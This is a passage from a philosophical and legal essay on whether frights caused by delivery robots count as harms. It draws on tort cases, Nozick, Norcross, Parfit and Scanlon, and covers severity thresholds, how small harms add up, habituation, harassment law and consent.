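In the tort of assault, "apprehension" means expecting the blow, not necessarily fearing it, so a boxer can sue over a punch that would not have worried him. A person can also be liable for pointing an unloaded gun at someone who doesn't know it is unloaded. But nobody can commit assault against a sleeping person, who expects nothing. Assault therefore covers much of what the Distress Thesis leaves out, but it does not cover pure startle, as the thesis does.

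| Case | Intent to touch, or to make someone expect a touch | Expectation of imminent contact |
|---|---|---|
| Street case | None | None before she jumps, perhaps a moment of it afterwards |
| Following case | None | Possibly, if the robot gets close |
| Arm case | None | Yes for the worker who does not know its reach, no for the other |
| Haunted-house case | Yes, if the robot lunges at visitors | Possibly, but they have agreed to it |
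| Ladder case | None | Probably none |

Most claims over frights caused by robots fail because nobody intended the fright. The robot cannot be sued, and the people who sent it out usually want it to avoid pedestrians. American courts also treat someone as intending a result if they know it is substantially certain to follow. A delivery company may know that its robots will alarm somebody this year, but courts are reluctant to infer intent from a statistical prediction about people the defendant cannot identify. Someone frightened through carelessness would have to sue for negligence, where it is much harder to recover for fright.

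An operator who drives a robot straight at a stranger to make her think it will hit her probably commits assault, even if he always meant to brake. If he instead has the robot creep up behind her to make her jump, he intends to frighten her but not necessarily to make her expect contact, and she may not expect it. This second prank fits the tort of assault less well, though it could easily be the nastier of the two.

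None of this strictly contradicts Thomson, who allows that law can create claims people would not otherwise have. She even holds that, apart from law and private commitments, threatening to kill someone to stop them giving a speech infringes no claim. But *The Realm of Rights* begins by contrasting two kinds of legal right. Thomson has a right that her neighbours not leave rubbish outside her house except on Wednesdays, but only because of the town's regulations. She would have a right not to have her nose broken even without a law against it. The tavern keeper's wife seems to have a right of the second kind, since it is hard to believe that the man with the hatchet wronged her only because a court said so.

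Legislatures can also drop the requirement of intent, but the resulting law may cover too much. A British law of 1998 allowed courts to make orders against people whose behaviour caused, or was likely to cause, "harassment, alarm or distress". As Cornford explains, the applicant did not have to show that the person intended this, although the person had a defence if they could prove that their conduct was reasonable in the circumstances. Breaking an order was a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. A robot operator who alarmed a pedestrian could easily have met the basic definition, but so could almost anyone at some time. Cornford would instead require a course of conduct that causes serious and justifiable anxiety about the safety of the local community. A single fright outside a block of flats would not meet this test, but operating a robot that regularly chased people down the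 same street might.

### Paying for fear

Even if frightening people infringes a claim, a company might offer to pay everyone its robots frighten and ask why it should have to stop. Nozick, an American philosopher who defended a state limited mainly to preventing force, theft and fraud, raised a more general version of this question in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He thought of people's rights as boundaries around them, and in a section called "Fear and Prohibition" he asked why we do not allow people to cross those boundaries as long as they compensate their victims.

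Part of his answer is that people fear some acts even when they know they will be paid. Someone who hears that a neighbour broke an arm and received $2,000 may think the neighbour lucky. But if a stranger tells him, "I may break your arm in the next month", and promises the same sum, he will probably spend the month jumping at noises. He would not be nearly so nervous if the stranger had said he might take his car and compensate him fully. Nozick's argument can be set out in four steps:

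1. If people could commit assault on condition that they paid compensation, everyone would fear assault.
2. Each attacker would compensate his own victims, but many frightened people would never be attacked.
3. No particular attacker caused their fear, so nobody would compensate them for it.
4. The public therefore has a legitimate interest in prohibiting assault, and not just in making attackers pay.

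Nozick considers several ways to avoid the argument. Attackers could bribe their victims to keep the attacks secret, but people would know that the system allowed secret attacks and would worry even more. Or a very rich man could announce that he might attack people, and pay everyone who was frightened by the announcement. Some people would still worry that they had missed an announcement, but Nozick admits that this fear might be too slight to justify a prohibition.

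He was also puzzled that people should be afraid when the payment would leave them better off overall. His explanation is that people fear parts of a package, even when the total is good for them. A man may sincerely think a broken arm plus a generous cheque is a good bargain and still dread the moment his arm breaks. The payment can make up for the break without making him any less afraid beforehand.

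Rabinowitz (1978), in *Emergent Problems and Optimal Solutions*, a doctoral thesis that Thomson supervised, objected that Nozick's argument from fear is irrelevant to whether people have a natural right against assault. Nozick already held that nobody is a resource for anyone else, and that seems enough to forbid assault even if nobody is afraid. Rabinowitz also thought the argument was inconsistent with Nozick's usual method. It condemns a single attack because of the effects of a general policy, whereas Nozick usually judged each use of force as if only two people were involved. Nozick himself wondered whether the argument was "too utilitarian". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, he never responded to the extensive criticism of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*.

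Rabinowitz's objection weakens the argument as an account of where rights come from. It does less to weaken the argument as a reason for prohibiting an act that people already have a right against, which is how Nozick mainly uses it. In a footnote, he says that an act must cross the boundary of someone's rights before the question of prohibiting it arises. Widespread fear cannot create that right, because people could then get rid of any neighbour they feared enough.

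### Streets with robots on them

Nozick's argument gives little direct support to a ban on frightening robots, because it applies only to acts that people both fear in advance and have a right against. A startle crosses a boundary if Thomson is right about distress, but few people would spend a month dreading one, especially if they knew they would be compensated. People might well dread being followed, but that crosses a boundary only if Thomson is wrong about reasonable fear.

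Collisions are a much clearer case, because a robot that knocks someone down has certainly crossed a boundary, and people would fear being knocked down even if the company paid promptly. Macau's legislators have proposed requiring operators to buy liability insurance. This would compensate the people whom robots injured, but not the many others who became nervous of walking on the same pavements. If Nozick is right, a city needs to prevent collisions as well as ensure that victims are compensated. Reliable prevention would also give people less reason to fear the harmless robots, since much of the trouble with a strange machine is not knowing whether it is safe.

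Fear can also build up even when no single act would cause it. Nozick describes activities that each carry too small a chance of injury to worry about but together make people afraid. One company's robot might alarm nobody, but three hundred robots from a dozen companies made an old man give up his walk. No company would have caused a separate share of his fear, and removing one robot would probably not reduce it. Banning all three hundred would be excessive, since he did not mind the first few. Nozick saw that someone would then have to decide which activities to allow, and a city could do that by limiting the number of permits.

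He also asked whether people who grew up among such risks would come to accept them. If they did, the fear would not be a very deep reason for prohibition. In a footnote, he wondered whether those who impose a risk could hand out tranquillisers, or whether frightened people should have to tranquillise themselves. The suggestion raises the same doubt as Thomson's point about steeling oneself. Even if people can be made not to mind something, it does not follow that they should have to be, particularly when the robots are new and the people were using the street first.

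A city can require delivery robots to overtake pedestrians or drop back even if philosophers still disagree about natural rights. Nozick might think such a rule exceeds the state's proper role. For Thomson, though, the rule could give a pedestrian a claim against the company, just as Thomson had a claim against neighbours who put their rubbish out on the wrong day.

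## Slight frights, thresholds and repetition

Most of the frights that robots cause are probably slight. A pedestrian jumps, sees what startled her and walks on, and may have forgotten it by the next corner. Hardly anyone thinks a court should hear about it, but people can think so for two reasons. The no-harm view is that a slight fright is not a harm, while the too-small view is that it is a harm but not one worth acting on.

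Feinberg's account supports the no-harm view, because a slight jump sets back no interest. Shiffrin's does too, because the clash with the person's will is too mild to count as harm. The counterfactual comparative account supports the too-small view. In the invented walk, a pedestrian whose well-being dropped from 5 units a minute to 2 for two minutes suffered a harm of 6 units. Rabenberg would see nothing odd in a harm that minor.

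Suppose a pedestrian would want $20 to put up with being startled, and a lawsuit over it would cost $5,000. Both views imply that the court should turn her away. But if she could report the fright on her phone and receive $20 a minute later, there would be no reason to refuse her on the too-small view, while on the no-harm view there would still be nothing to compensate her for. The views also differ about repeated frights, since sixty of them might add up to a significant harm if each is a tiny harm, but not if each is no harm at all.

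### Reasons for and against a threshold

People who live close together startle each other all the time by sneezing, dropping trays or running for buses. If every fright were grounds for a legal complaint, everybody would have to move about very carefully, and that loss of freedom would be worse than the frights. This is a good reason not to punish people for sneezing, but it depends more on the value of what they were doing than on the size of the fright. It does not apply to a man who hides behind a hedge to make his elderly neighbour jump, even if she recovers in seconds, because nobody needs the freedom to do that.

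The burden of enforcement is more closely related to the size of the fright. A court that spends a day on a two-second fright has one day less for injuries such as broken legs. But lawsuits take an unusual amount of time and money, while a city inspector could handle a hundred complaints about the same street corner in an afternoon. The burden of enforcement therefore supports a threshold for lawsuits, but not necessarily for regulation.

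Fright is also easy to fake. An X-ray can show whether an arm is broken, but nobody can check a week later whether someone's heart raced for a minute. Serious effects tend to leave evidence, such as missed work or visits to a doctor, so a rule that requires them makes lying harder. Faking may be less of a problem with robots that carry cameras, since a recording could show whether the person jumped.

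The obvious objection to any threshold is that it has to be arbitrary. If five minutes of terror are enough, it is hard to see why four minutes and fifty seconds are not. This is more of a problem for the no-harm view, which has to explain how ten extra seconds turn something harmless into a harm. Arbitrary lines are common in legal rules. Voting needs some age limit, for example, and eighteen is a sensible one even though people's judgment doesn't suddenly improve on that birthday.

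### The horses on Main Street

On 1 April 1891, Annie Mitchell was about to board a streetcar in Rochester, New York, when another of the company's cars came down the street, pulled by horses that turned towards her. By the time they stopped, she was standing between their heads. She testified that the fright made her lose consciousness and caused a miscarriage, and doctors agreed that the shock could have done so. Judge Martin, in *Mitchell v. Rochester Railway Co* (1896), assumed that the driver had been careless and that she had not, but ruled for the company anyway. The reasoning had three parts:

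1. Nobody can recover damages for fright alone, so nobody can recover for its consequences either, which merely show how bad the fright was.
2. Allowing such claims would lead to a flood of lawsuits over injuries that are easy to fake and hard to value.
3. The miscarriage resulted from an unusual combination of circumstances that the company could not reasonably have anticipated.

The first part confuses a fright that someone wants compensation for with a fright that causes something else. If a stranger's careless nudge sends you down a flight of stairs, you deserve compensation for your broken leg, even if you deserve none for the nudge itself. The second part is a sensible worry about trivial claims, but a miscarriage is neither trivial nor easy to fake. It is difficult to determine whether the fright caused it, but courts regularly decide difficult questions about causes.

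Other American courts nevertheless found the reasoning persuasive, including the Arkansas court in *St. Louis, I. M. & S. R. Co. v. Bragg*. English judges soon decided differently. *Page v Smith*, a later English case, mentions a 1901 decision about a pregnant woman who was terrified when a cart and horses burst into the pub where she worked. She gave birth prematurely, and the court allowed her claim although nothing had hit her.

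New York abandoned Mitchell's rule in 1961. Rabin (2009) writes in *Emotional Distress in Tort Law* that American courts continued to limit claims for careless frights, often to people within the "zone of danger", where they risked serious physical harm. The woman in the street case would probably fail that test however frightened she was, because as far as anyone knows the robot could not have hurt her.

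Rabin adds that the zone of danger rule has a threshold in practice. A jury would regard most near misses as too trivial to bother with, so few people sue. An ordinary person might tell someone who says they are still traumatised by careless driving that missed them to "get over it". Few people would say that to someone who had just learned that their drinking water had contained dangerous chemicals for years. Yet American courts have been much more reluctant to compensate anxiety about such exposure, partly because so many people could claim for it. Their limits on liability therefore don't depend only on how bad a fright is.

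### Hillsborough and the hospital lift

The crush at Hillsborough football stadium on 15 April 1989 killed Sarah Hicks, 19, and her sister Victoria, 15. Their parents sued for what the girls had suffered before they died. The House of Lords' *Hicks and Others v Wright* (1992) records that the chief constable did not contest his liability to people who had suffered damage, and that the parents' lawyer said they had sued to mark their anger, not for the money. The parents lost, and e-lawresources' *Hicks v Chief Constable of South Yorkshire* quotes Lord Bridge's statement that "fear by itself, of whatever degree, is a normal human emotion", for which courts can award nothing.

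The words "of whatever degree" mean that the rule is not a threshold of severity. Fear was the wrong kind of thing to claim for, however terrified the sisters were. The reason given is weak, since pain is a normal response to a broken leg and courts compensate people for it. A better reason might be that a court can verify a physical injury before it puts a price on feelings, but nobody could seriously doubt that people dying in that crush were afraid.

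The judgment also mentions an age limit that no theory of harm could justify exactly. A British statute gave parents a fixed sum, originally £3,500, for the death of a child who was still a minor. Mr and Mrs Hicks could claim it for Victoria but not for Sarah, who was 19. Parliament set the limit because it wanted a simple rule, not because it thought parents grieve less for an older child, and every simple rule of this kind will treat some very similar people differently.

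Magrath (1994), in *Claustrophobia and fear not compensatable*, reports a milder case, closer to an ordinary fright. An overloaded lift trapped Mr and Mrs Reilly for an hour and twenty minutes when they were visiting their newborn grandson at a Liverpool maternity hospital. Mr Reilly, who was 61 and had angina, sweated, thought he would choke, and could not walk when he first got out. For a time he couldn't sleep, and he had chest pains. Mrs Reilly, who was already claustrophobic, struggled to breathe and had nightmares for a few days.

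The lift had often jammed before, and the health authority admitted breaching its duty of care. The trial judge awarded the couple £1,750 each, but the Court of Appeal overturned the awards because they had suffered only normal emotions and the accompanying physical reactions, and the law required a recognisable psychiatric condition. *Page v Smith* similarly requires a disturbance "outside the range of normal human experience". That phrase must describe the reaction rather than the event, because being trapped in a lift for eighty minutes while your husband clutches his chest is already outside most people's normal experience.

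The court concluded that the Reillys had suffered no damage, but English judges use "damage" to mean loss that can be compensated in negligence. Their rulings are therefore poor evidence about whether a fright is a harm. The Reillys lost the use of eighty minutes, and then some of their sleep and health. On Feinberg's account, those losses are setbacks to their interests, and on the counterfactual account the couple were plainly worse off.

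### "Serious and prolonged"

Canada has replaced the requirement of a psychiatric illness with a more direct test of severity. Hafeez-Baig and English describe the leading case, *Saadati v. Moorhead* (2017), in *Re-thinking the Requirement for a "Recognisable Psychiatric Illness"*. Saadati, a truck driver, was in a collision, and the other side admitted liability. He proved no physical injury, and no expert diagnosed a mental illness, but friends and relatives testified that his personality had changed and that he had trouble thinking. The trial judge awarded him $100,000. An appeal court set the award aside because he had not proved a recognised condition, but the Supreme Court of Canada restored it.

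Justice Brown reasoned that courts compensate people for physical injuries without requiring a medical name for the injury, so it is unfair to require one for mental injuries. Psychiatrists also revise their manuals over time, and write them for diagnosis, not for deciding who should be compensated. The disturbance must still be "serious and prolonged" and go beyond the annoyances, anxieties and fears of ordinary life. BC Injury Law's *Mental Injury Compensable Without "Recognized Psychiatric Condition"* quotes the judgment's remark that there is "no legally cognizable right to happiness".

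Hafeez-Baig and English object that the court gave judges no workable way to tell which disturbances are serious enough. They would still require an illness but let an expert testify that a condition is real even if it is not yet in the diagnostic manuals. This would probably make decisions more consistent, but some arbitrariness would remain because diagnoses have arbitrary limits too. Generalised anxiety disorder, for example, requires six months of worry, and few people would call five months of worry a different sort of experience. Hafeez-Baig and English accept that mental disturbances form a spectrum and doubt that anyone could find a precise criterion for the cases in the middle.

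Judges can disagree about how serious someone's distress is, as they did in a later case from Ontario. After an operation, hospital staff gave Craig Bothwell a blood thinner instead of the drug he was supposed to have, and he remained angry and frustrated about it. Canadian Lawyer's *Mere psychological upset not sufficient for mental injury claim* reports that the trial judge thought his feelings were serious and went beyond ordinary annoyance. In 2023, the Ontario Court of Appeal disagreed. According to UBC Wiki's *Negligent infliction of mental injury*, that court told judges to consider how badly the disturbance affected the person's thinking and daily activities, how long this lasted, and what treatment they sought.

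A passing fright could never meet the Canadian test, because it is not prolonged. In the earlier variant of the street case, the woman recovers from her fright that night and develops no disorder, but then stays in after dark for months. She could not claim in England. She might pass the threshold in Canada, because the court would look at how much of her daily life she had given up. The Canadian test better captures the kind of loss that Feinberg thought mattered.

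### A law without a threshold

English judges have recently shown that a court doesn't need to require a minimum severity. The Court of Appeal's *Farley and others v Paymaster trading as Equiniti* (2025) concerned a company that had mailed police officers' pension statements to old addresses. The officers said they had suffered anxiety, alarm and distress because strangers might have opened the letters. The company's barrister argued that police officers, who face danger in their work, could not really be distressed about a pension forecast.

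Data protection law entitles people to compensation for "non-material damage", and the company wanted the court to add a threshold of seriousness. It could cite an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice who had argued for something similar in an Austrian case. He thought paying people for fleeting displeasure was inefficient and hard to distinguish from paying them for nothing. The EU's judges rejected his advice because the legislation contains no threshold and requires courts to interpret damage broadly, and because national thresholds would weaken people's protection. They later accepted that fear could in principle count as damage, in the case of a Bulgarian woman who worried about blackmail or kidnapping after hackers exposed the data of six million people.

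Those decisions did not bind the English court, but it followed them in August 2025. It noted that English law does have a threshold for misuse of private information, a closely related wrong, but saw no reason why the two types of claim had to follow the same rule.

Under the court's ruling, people still have to show that an unpleasant feeling amounted to damage. According to Freshfields' *Court of Appeal considers threshold for damage in data protection claims*, a fear that someone will misuse personal data must be "well-founded". 2TG's *Farley v Paymaster* (2025) adds that courts judge this by what was known when the person was afraid, so an officer's fear could be well-founded even if nobody ever opened the envelope. Judges therefore examine whether the fear made sense rather than how bad it was.

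The case also provides some evidence about false claims. More than fifteen distinctive phrases recurred in the officers' statements, and 82 officers said they were "baffled and frustrated". The court thought their lawyers had probably drafted these passages, and would not call the officers liars without hearing from them. That is fair to the officers, but the repetition also suggests that once people can claim money for small distress, lawyers can produce descriptions of it in bulk.

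To limit costs, a barrister for the information regulator suggested that courts could handle small claims through simpler procedures. In an earlier data case, a judge found only a very modest degree of distress and awarded £250. A legislature could set a similar sum for people whom robots frighten through a breach of the rules. The main difficulty would be deciding what the rules are, rather than how frightened someone has to be.

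### Sixty frights a day

Courts mostly consider one frightened person at a time, but a company with many robots causes frights at a fairly steady rate. Suppose it has 200 robots, each robot meets 300 people a day, and one meeting in a thousand frightens someone. That makes 60,000 meetings and 60 frights a day, or 21,900 frights a year. If each fright happens to a different person and does no lasting damage, no one person has much to complain about.

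To compare these frights with a serious injury, suppose that someone with a broken hip loses 10 units of well-being a minute, for 16 waking hours a day, over 30 days. The total loss is 10 × 60 × 16 × 30 = 288,000 units. The table uses the two frights from the invented walk.

| Type of fright | Loss to each person | Frights needed to match a broken hip | Time for the fleet to cause them |
|---|---|---|---|
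| Slight jump | 6 units | 48,000 | 800 days |
| Two minutes of fear | 50 units | 5,760 | 96 days |

If it makes sense to add up different people's losses, sixty slight frights amount to far less than one broken hip, but a little over two years of them would equal it. On the no-harm view, the total harm is zero after any number of years, though Feinberg would still count how many people disliked the frights when deciding whether to regulate them as an offense.

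Norcross (1997), in *Comparing Harms*, defends adding of this kind in a much more extreme case. He argues that some enormous number of mild headaches would be worse than one premature death. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Enough mild headaches would be worse than one sprained ankle, enough sprained ankles would be worse than one broken ankle, and so on in small steps up to death.
2. If A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C.
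3. So one death is better than some very large number of mild headaches.

A similar series could run from slight jumps to two minutes of terror, then to a sprained wrist and finally to a broken hip.

One could resist the conclusion by rejecting at least one step in the series. Perhaps death is so bad that no number of lesser misfortunes could outweigh it. Norcross replies that it would then be worse for one person to die than for every sentient being in the universe to suffer severe mutilation, which is very hard to believe. It is even less plausible that no number of lesser misfortunes could outweigh a broken hip, since people recover from broken hips.

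The other way is to deny premise 2. Norcross illustrates the problem with doing so by imagining a runaway trolley whose driver can steer it so that it kills one person, breaks the legs of a million people, or gives ten billion people headaches. If the death is better than the broken legs, and the broken legs are better than the headaches, but the headaches are better than the death, then whatever the driver picks, another choice would have been better.

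Larry Temkin suggested a model that limits how bad a small pain can be, however long it lasts. On a scale of badness from 0 to 10, two years of torture might score 7, while a hangnail could never score more than 1. If frights had a similar limit, a million of them might still be less bad than a broken hip. Temkin was comparing pains within one life, but it is tempting to apply his model to pains spread across many people too.

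Norcross objects that Temkin also accepted a series in which each pain is slightly milder than the last but lasts much longer, and is therefore worse overall. If two years of torture score 7, four years of something almost as bad must score more than 7, and eight years of the next pain must score more still. The scores keep rising, so they can never fall to a hangnail's maximum of 1. A ceiling on the total badness of slight frights would have the same problem. Somewhere between terror and a slight jump, making each fright very slightly milder would have to matter more than any increase in their number.

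Norcross also points out that people already seem to accept this kind of adding. A national speed limit of 50 miles an hour in the United States would save many lives, but most people don't think the country is obliged to have one, even though the only benefit of driving faster is convenience. If it is acceptable to let some people die so that many others arrive sooner, many small benefits can together outweigh some deaths.

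But the drivers who enjoy higher speeds are mostly the same people who run the extra risk. Each of them might reasonably think the risk worth taking, which is not true of an innocent person whose death would cure other people's headaches. Norcross argues that it makes no difference whether anyone can identify the victims of a high speed limit. In his example, a device will randomly save one of two condemned prisoners, but an official unplugs it and both die. Nobody can say which prisoner would have lived, and there may be no fact of the matter, yet what the official did is as bad as killing one person. That seems right, but it shows only that an anonymous death is as bad as any other, not that it is irrelevant whether people share in the benefits of the risks they face.

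### When each contribution is too small to notice

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British philosopher Derek Parfit discussed small effects using a case he called the harmless torturers. In the past, each of a thousand torturers turned the dial on one victim's machine a thousand times, which caused that victim agony. Now each torturer presses a button that turns the dial on all thousand machines once. The victims suffer just as much as before, but no torturer makes any victim's pain noticeably worse. Parfit thought it absurd to conclude that the torturers no longer do anything wrong. He argued that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together cause harm, even if no single act harms anyone.

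Parfit's example does not show that sixty frights to sixty people can equal a broken hip, because his torturers leave each victim in agony, whereas the robots startle each person only once. The example is more relevant to someone who lives on a busy delivery route. If thirty companies' robots pass her door and together make the street unbearable, no company can excuse itself by saying that she would not have noticed its robots alone.

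Norcross discusses a related puzzle by Warren Quinn about a man attached to a machine with 1,001 settings, each delivering slightly more electric current than the last. The man gets $10,000 each time he moves up a setting and can't feel the difference between adjacent settings, so he keeps going until he is in terrible pain. Norcross replies that some of the steps must have made him less comfortable, since he wasn't screaming at the beginning and is screaming at the end.

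A delivery company could do something similar to pedestrians. If it made its robots slightly faster every month, people might not notice any single increase, but after three years they might be jumping out of the way. The company could not truthfully say that none of its changes had made anyone's walk worse. It would need to compare the robots' current speed with their original speed, not with last month's.

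### Limits on adding people's frights together

Many philosophers reject the idea that small losses to different people can simply add up to outweigh a large loss to one. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon imagines that equipment has fallen on a man called Jones in a television station's transmitter room and is giving him painful electric shocks. Rescuers can free him only by interrupting a World Cup match for fifteen minutes, and the match has an hour to go. Scanlon thinks they should free him at once, however many people are watching, because each viewer would miss only fifteen minutes of football and no one would bear the combined loss.

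The same could be said of the frights. After 800 days, 48,000 people have each jumped once, and no single person has suffered all 288,000 units of fear. Most of those people would be embarrassed to have their fright compared with a broken hip.

Refusing to add up losses across people goes too far, because it gives no reason to save a thousand people from a broken leg rather than one. Frances Kamm and Alex Voorhoeve therefore defend a compromise in which lesser losses count against a greater one only if they are serious enough in comparison. Voorhoeve's test is roughly whether you could justifiably spare yourself the lesser loss while a stranger suffered the greater one. You might be justified in saving your own leg rather than a stranger's life, but not in letting a stranger break a hip to avoid being startled yourself. On this test, no number of slight frights could outweigh a broken hip.

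This compromise fits most people's judgments better than simple addition does, but it gives odd results when the serious injury is very unlikely. Suppose that fitting the robots with a chime would prevent all sixty frights a day, or 219,000 over ten years, but would also make one cyclist in that time swerve, fall and break a hip. If we compare only what eventually happens to people, the compromise seems to forbid the chime. Yet in a city of half a million, each resident would avoid 0.44 frights on average in exchange for about a one in 500,000 chance of being that cyclist, and people take similar risks to go out for a newspaper.

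It seems reasonable to accept the chime and still rescue Jones. Before anyone knows who will fall, the chime is a good trade-off for almost every resident, including the cyclist who later falls. Once Jones is lying under the equipment, he could have no reason to accept any trade-off. So a city can add up slight frights when deciding on general precautions, without supposing that a crowd's frights could justify leaving someone with a broken hip on the pavement.

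The city will usually be weighing frights against things that are just as minor. If each robot waited five seconds at each of its 300 daily encounters, it would lose 1,500 seconds, or 25 minutes, a day. The city would then have to decide whether sparing sixty people a fright is worth delivering some parcels later. Even Scanlon could decide this by the number of people affected, because nobody on either side has much at stake.

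However, paying for every fright may leave too little money for people who were injured. At $50 per fright, the company would owe about $1.1 million a year. Rabin describes a similar problem with asbestos, where claims bankrupted so many companies that courts had to consider who most deserved the remaining money. Even if every fright was a small harm, a threshold for frights could be justified if it kept enough money for a child who had lost her teeth.

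### The same person again

At one fright per thousand meetings, someone who meets ten robots a day would have between three and four frights a year. That assumes the tenth robot is as startling as the first, which is probably wrong. A person's response to a repeated event can weaken, which psychologists call habituation, or strengthen, which they call sensitization.

There is some evidence that people get used to robots. In one exploratory experiment, a robot approached 21 people from the front six times while researchers looked for signs of startle or surprise. They repeated this after the participants had hands-on training with the robot, and the results suggested that training could help. The same group's *Expectable Motion Unit* (2021) measured how often robots set off involuntary movements in 29 people at different speeds and distances. People showed significantly more signs of startle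 at the first approach than at later ones.

If the same is true on pavements, a new fleet will cause most of its frights in its first few weeks, and after that will mainly frighten visitors. But participants in a laboratory expect the robot to do something and see it again within minutes, while a pedestrian who turns round to find a robot behind her may not have thought about robots for a month. Habituation also tends to wear off with time, and getting used to a robot approaching from the front may not help much with one that appears from behind.

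Repetition can also make a fright worse. In *Habituation: A Dual-Process Theory* (1970), the American psychologists Philip Groves and Richard Thompson proposed that a repeated stimulus sets off both habituation and sensitization, and that the response depends on which is stronger. Intense stimuli are more likely to sensitize, and surroundings matter too. In an experiment published in 1974, Michael Davis played the same series of loud tones to two groups of rats. The rats with quiet background noise startled less as the series went on, while those with louder background noise startled more. The same robot could therefore become less startling in a quiet suburb and more startling beside a busy road, although results from rats may not apply to pedestrians.

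In *Nason v. West* (1900), a motor carriage frightened a horse, which bolted and caused $17.45 of damage to its wagon and harness. The horse had no physical injury, but the court that first heard the case added $25 because the horse had become sensitized. It would now take fright more easily and was worth less. The fright clearly left the horse in a worse condition, as Feinberg's account of harm requires. A person has no market value, but someone who jumps at every sound behind her for a year is also worse off.

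Wariness between frights may matter more than the frights themselves. Suppose that after two bad experiences a woman spends her daily twenty-minute walk listening for wheels, and that this makes the walk one unit a minute less pleasant. Over a year she loses 20 × 365 = 7,300 units, compared with 24 from four slight frights. She has no disorder and has not changed her route. Multiplying the loss from one fright by the number of frights would miss nearly all of her loss.

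### Harassment and the course of conduct

Negligence law deals poorly with losses that build up like this. In a 2007 English case, workers exposed to asbestos had developed scarring on their lungs that caused no symptoms. Insurance Law Monthly's *Pleural Plaques in the House of Lords* explains that the judges accepted the scarring as an injury but thought it too trivial to count as damage. The workers also faced a risk of future disease and were anxious about it. The legal scholar Stevens (2007) writes in *Johnston v NEI* that adding together several harms that the law ignores cannot produce one that it recognises.

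Harassment law comes closer to adding incidents together. The Protection from Harassment Act 1997, which applies in England and Wales, forbids a "course of conduct" that amounts to harassment, and usually requires conduct towards the same person on at least two occasions. Harassment includes alarming people or causing them distress, and victims can recover damages for anxiety even if they have no psychiatric illness. The Act applies only if the person responsible knows or ought to know that the conduct amounts to harassment, and it is a defence that the conduct was reasonable in the circumstances. So the type of distress for which the Reillys could not recover damages in negligence can be enough for a harassment claim.

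Repetition matters because it can prolong fear and because it is evidence about the person responsible. Someone who has been followed twice has grounds to expect a third time, so she may be afraid even when nobody is there. An operator whose robot alarms a woman once may have been unlucky, but if she complains and it happens again the next evening, he can't say he had no idea. English judges also look for behaviour that goes well beyond the irritations of daily life and becomes oppressive, so two slight frights would not be enough merely because the behaviour was repeated.

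A company cannot avoid liability merely because a machine caused the alarm. In *Ferguson v British Gas* (2009), the company kept sending a former customer bills and threatening letters for money she did not owe. It argued that she should have taken them less seriously because a computer had generated them. The Court of Appeal refused to throw out her claim, and one judge pointed out that people program computers and enter the information.

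A robot that frightens the same woman every evening is a harder case than the letters, which were addressed to her. Judges have described harassment as conduct targeted at a person, and a delivery robot may just be following a route that overlaps hers. Her claim would be much stronger if the company knew the robot was frightening her and kept sending it past her at the same time. An operator who repeatedly chased her with the robot for fun would clearly be targeting her.

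Sixty strangers who are each startled once are in a different position, because no one has pursued a course of conduct towards any of them, even if the company could have predicted almost exactly how many people it would startle. A court that hears their complaints separately will find sixty trivial incidents, so only a regulator can deal with the frights as a group.

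## Consent to being frightened

A busy haunted house frightens more people in an evening than the imaginary delivery fleet does in a day, yet hardly anyone wants a regulator to stop it. The obvious difference is that its visitors agreed to be frightened. When you consent to someone's act, you give up your claim that they not do it, and they gain what Thomson calls a privilege of doing it. If you tell a friend he may eat your salad, he doesn't wrong you by eating it, although he may still wrong your flatmate if half of it was hers.

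People need to consent only where they have a claim to waive. *Consent in Clinical Research* applies this to medical studies: if researchers would not wrong people by including them, those people have no claim to waive. Thomson thinks people have a claim against being startled but not against most fear. The operators of a haunted house would therefore need visitors' consent to startle them, but not to terrify them. That seems wrong, because someone who walked in by mistake could reasonably complain about both.

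### Does consent remove the harm?

The legal maxim on consent is *volenti non fit injuria*. *When Exceptions are the Norm* (Sarathy, Arnold and Scheutz, 2019) translates it as "to a willing person no injury is done". In *Actual, apparent and hypothetical consent in tort law*, Simons quotes a law dictionary that uses "wrong" instead of "injury", which is a better translation. Two people who agree to arm-wrestle don't wrong each other, even if one of them tears a muscle. Simons accepts that people can consent to conduct and still suffer harm from it, including emotional distress.

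On Feinberg's account, consent cannot undo a setback. A visitor who breaks a wrist in a haunted house loses the use of that wrist even if she accepted the risk. But the harm principle covers only setbacks that are also wrongs, so if her consent was valid, the state can't use the injury as a reason to close the haunted house. Cohen includes being wronged in the definition of harm, so he would call her broken wrist only a hurt. Perry would call it a harm with or without consent. For an ordinary fright, which sets back no interest, consent matters mainly because Feinberg gives an offense less weight when the person accepted the risk of it.

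On comparative accounts, harm depends only on well-being, which consent affects only by changing what people do or how they feel. Suppose two friends buy the same ticket for an hour in a haunted house. Each could have spent that hour at home at 5 units of well-being a minute, for a total of 300. The first friend has 50 minutes at 8 and ten bad minutes at −5, for a total of 350, so she gains 50. The second hates it and has 50 minutes at 1 and ten at −20, for a total of −150, so she suffers a harm of 450.

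On Shiffrin's account, harm is a state that clashes severely with a person's will, so what matters is whether people want to be in the state while they are in it. Their earlier consent is only a rough guide to that, because someone can willingly enter a state and then find it unbearable. The second friend agreed to go in, but ten minutes later she wanted above all to be outside. The first may have welcomed even the jolts. On Harman's version, where a bad state is enough for harm, consent makes no difference to whether someone is harmed.

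Being glad afterwards does not make up for a lack of consent. Shiffrin considers a patient who benefits from surgery she never agreed to. Even if she appreciates the result, she seems entitled to compensation for the harm of the operation, but she could not reasonably demand it if the surgeon had been saving her from something worse. Similarly, a pedestrian can complain if a prankster frightens her with a robot, even if she later enjoys telling the story. But if an operator saw a shop sign coming loose and used a robot to scare her out of its way, he could reasonably assume that she would have agreed, which lawyers call presumed consent.

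### Consenting and wanting

Simons describes a host who invites a bore to dinner out of obligation, hoping he will decline. If the bore comes, he isn't trespassing, because the host invited him. Likewise, a teenager who hates horror but goes along with her friends has consented to the frights as much as they have, provided nobody forced her.

A person can also want a fright without consenting to it. A horror fan walking home might be delighted if a robot leapt out of a hedge. Simons treats consent as a state of mind that people need not communicate. In one of his examples, Bob has told only his best friend that he would like to kiss Aya, and when she suddenly kisses him for a dare, he has no claim in tort. But Simons prefers to think of consent as a decision to permit something, and the fan has not decided anything. Thomson is inclined to think that permission takes effect only when the other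 person accepts it, so a secret wish would not count as consent.

### Why people pay to be frightened

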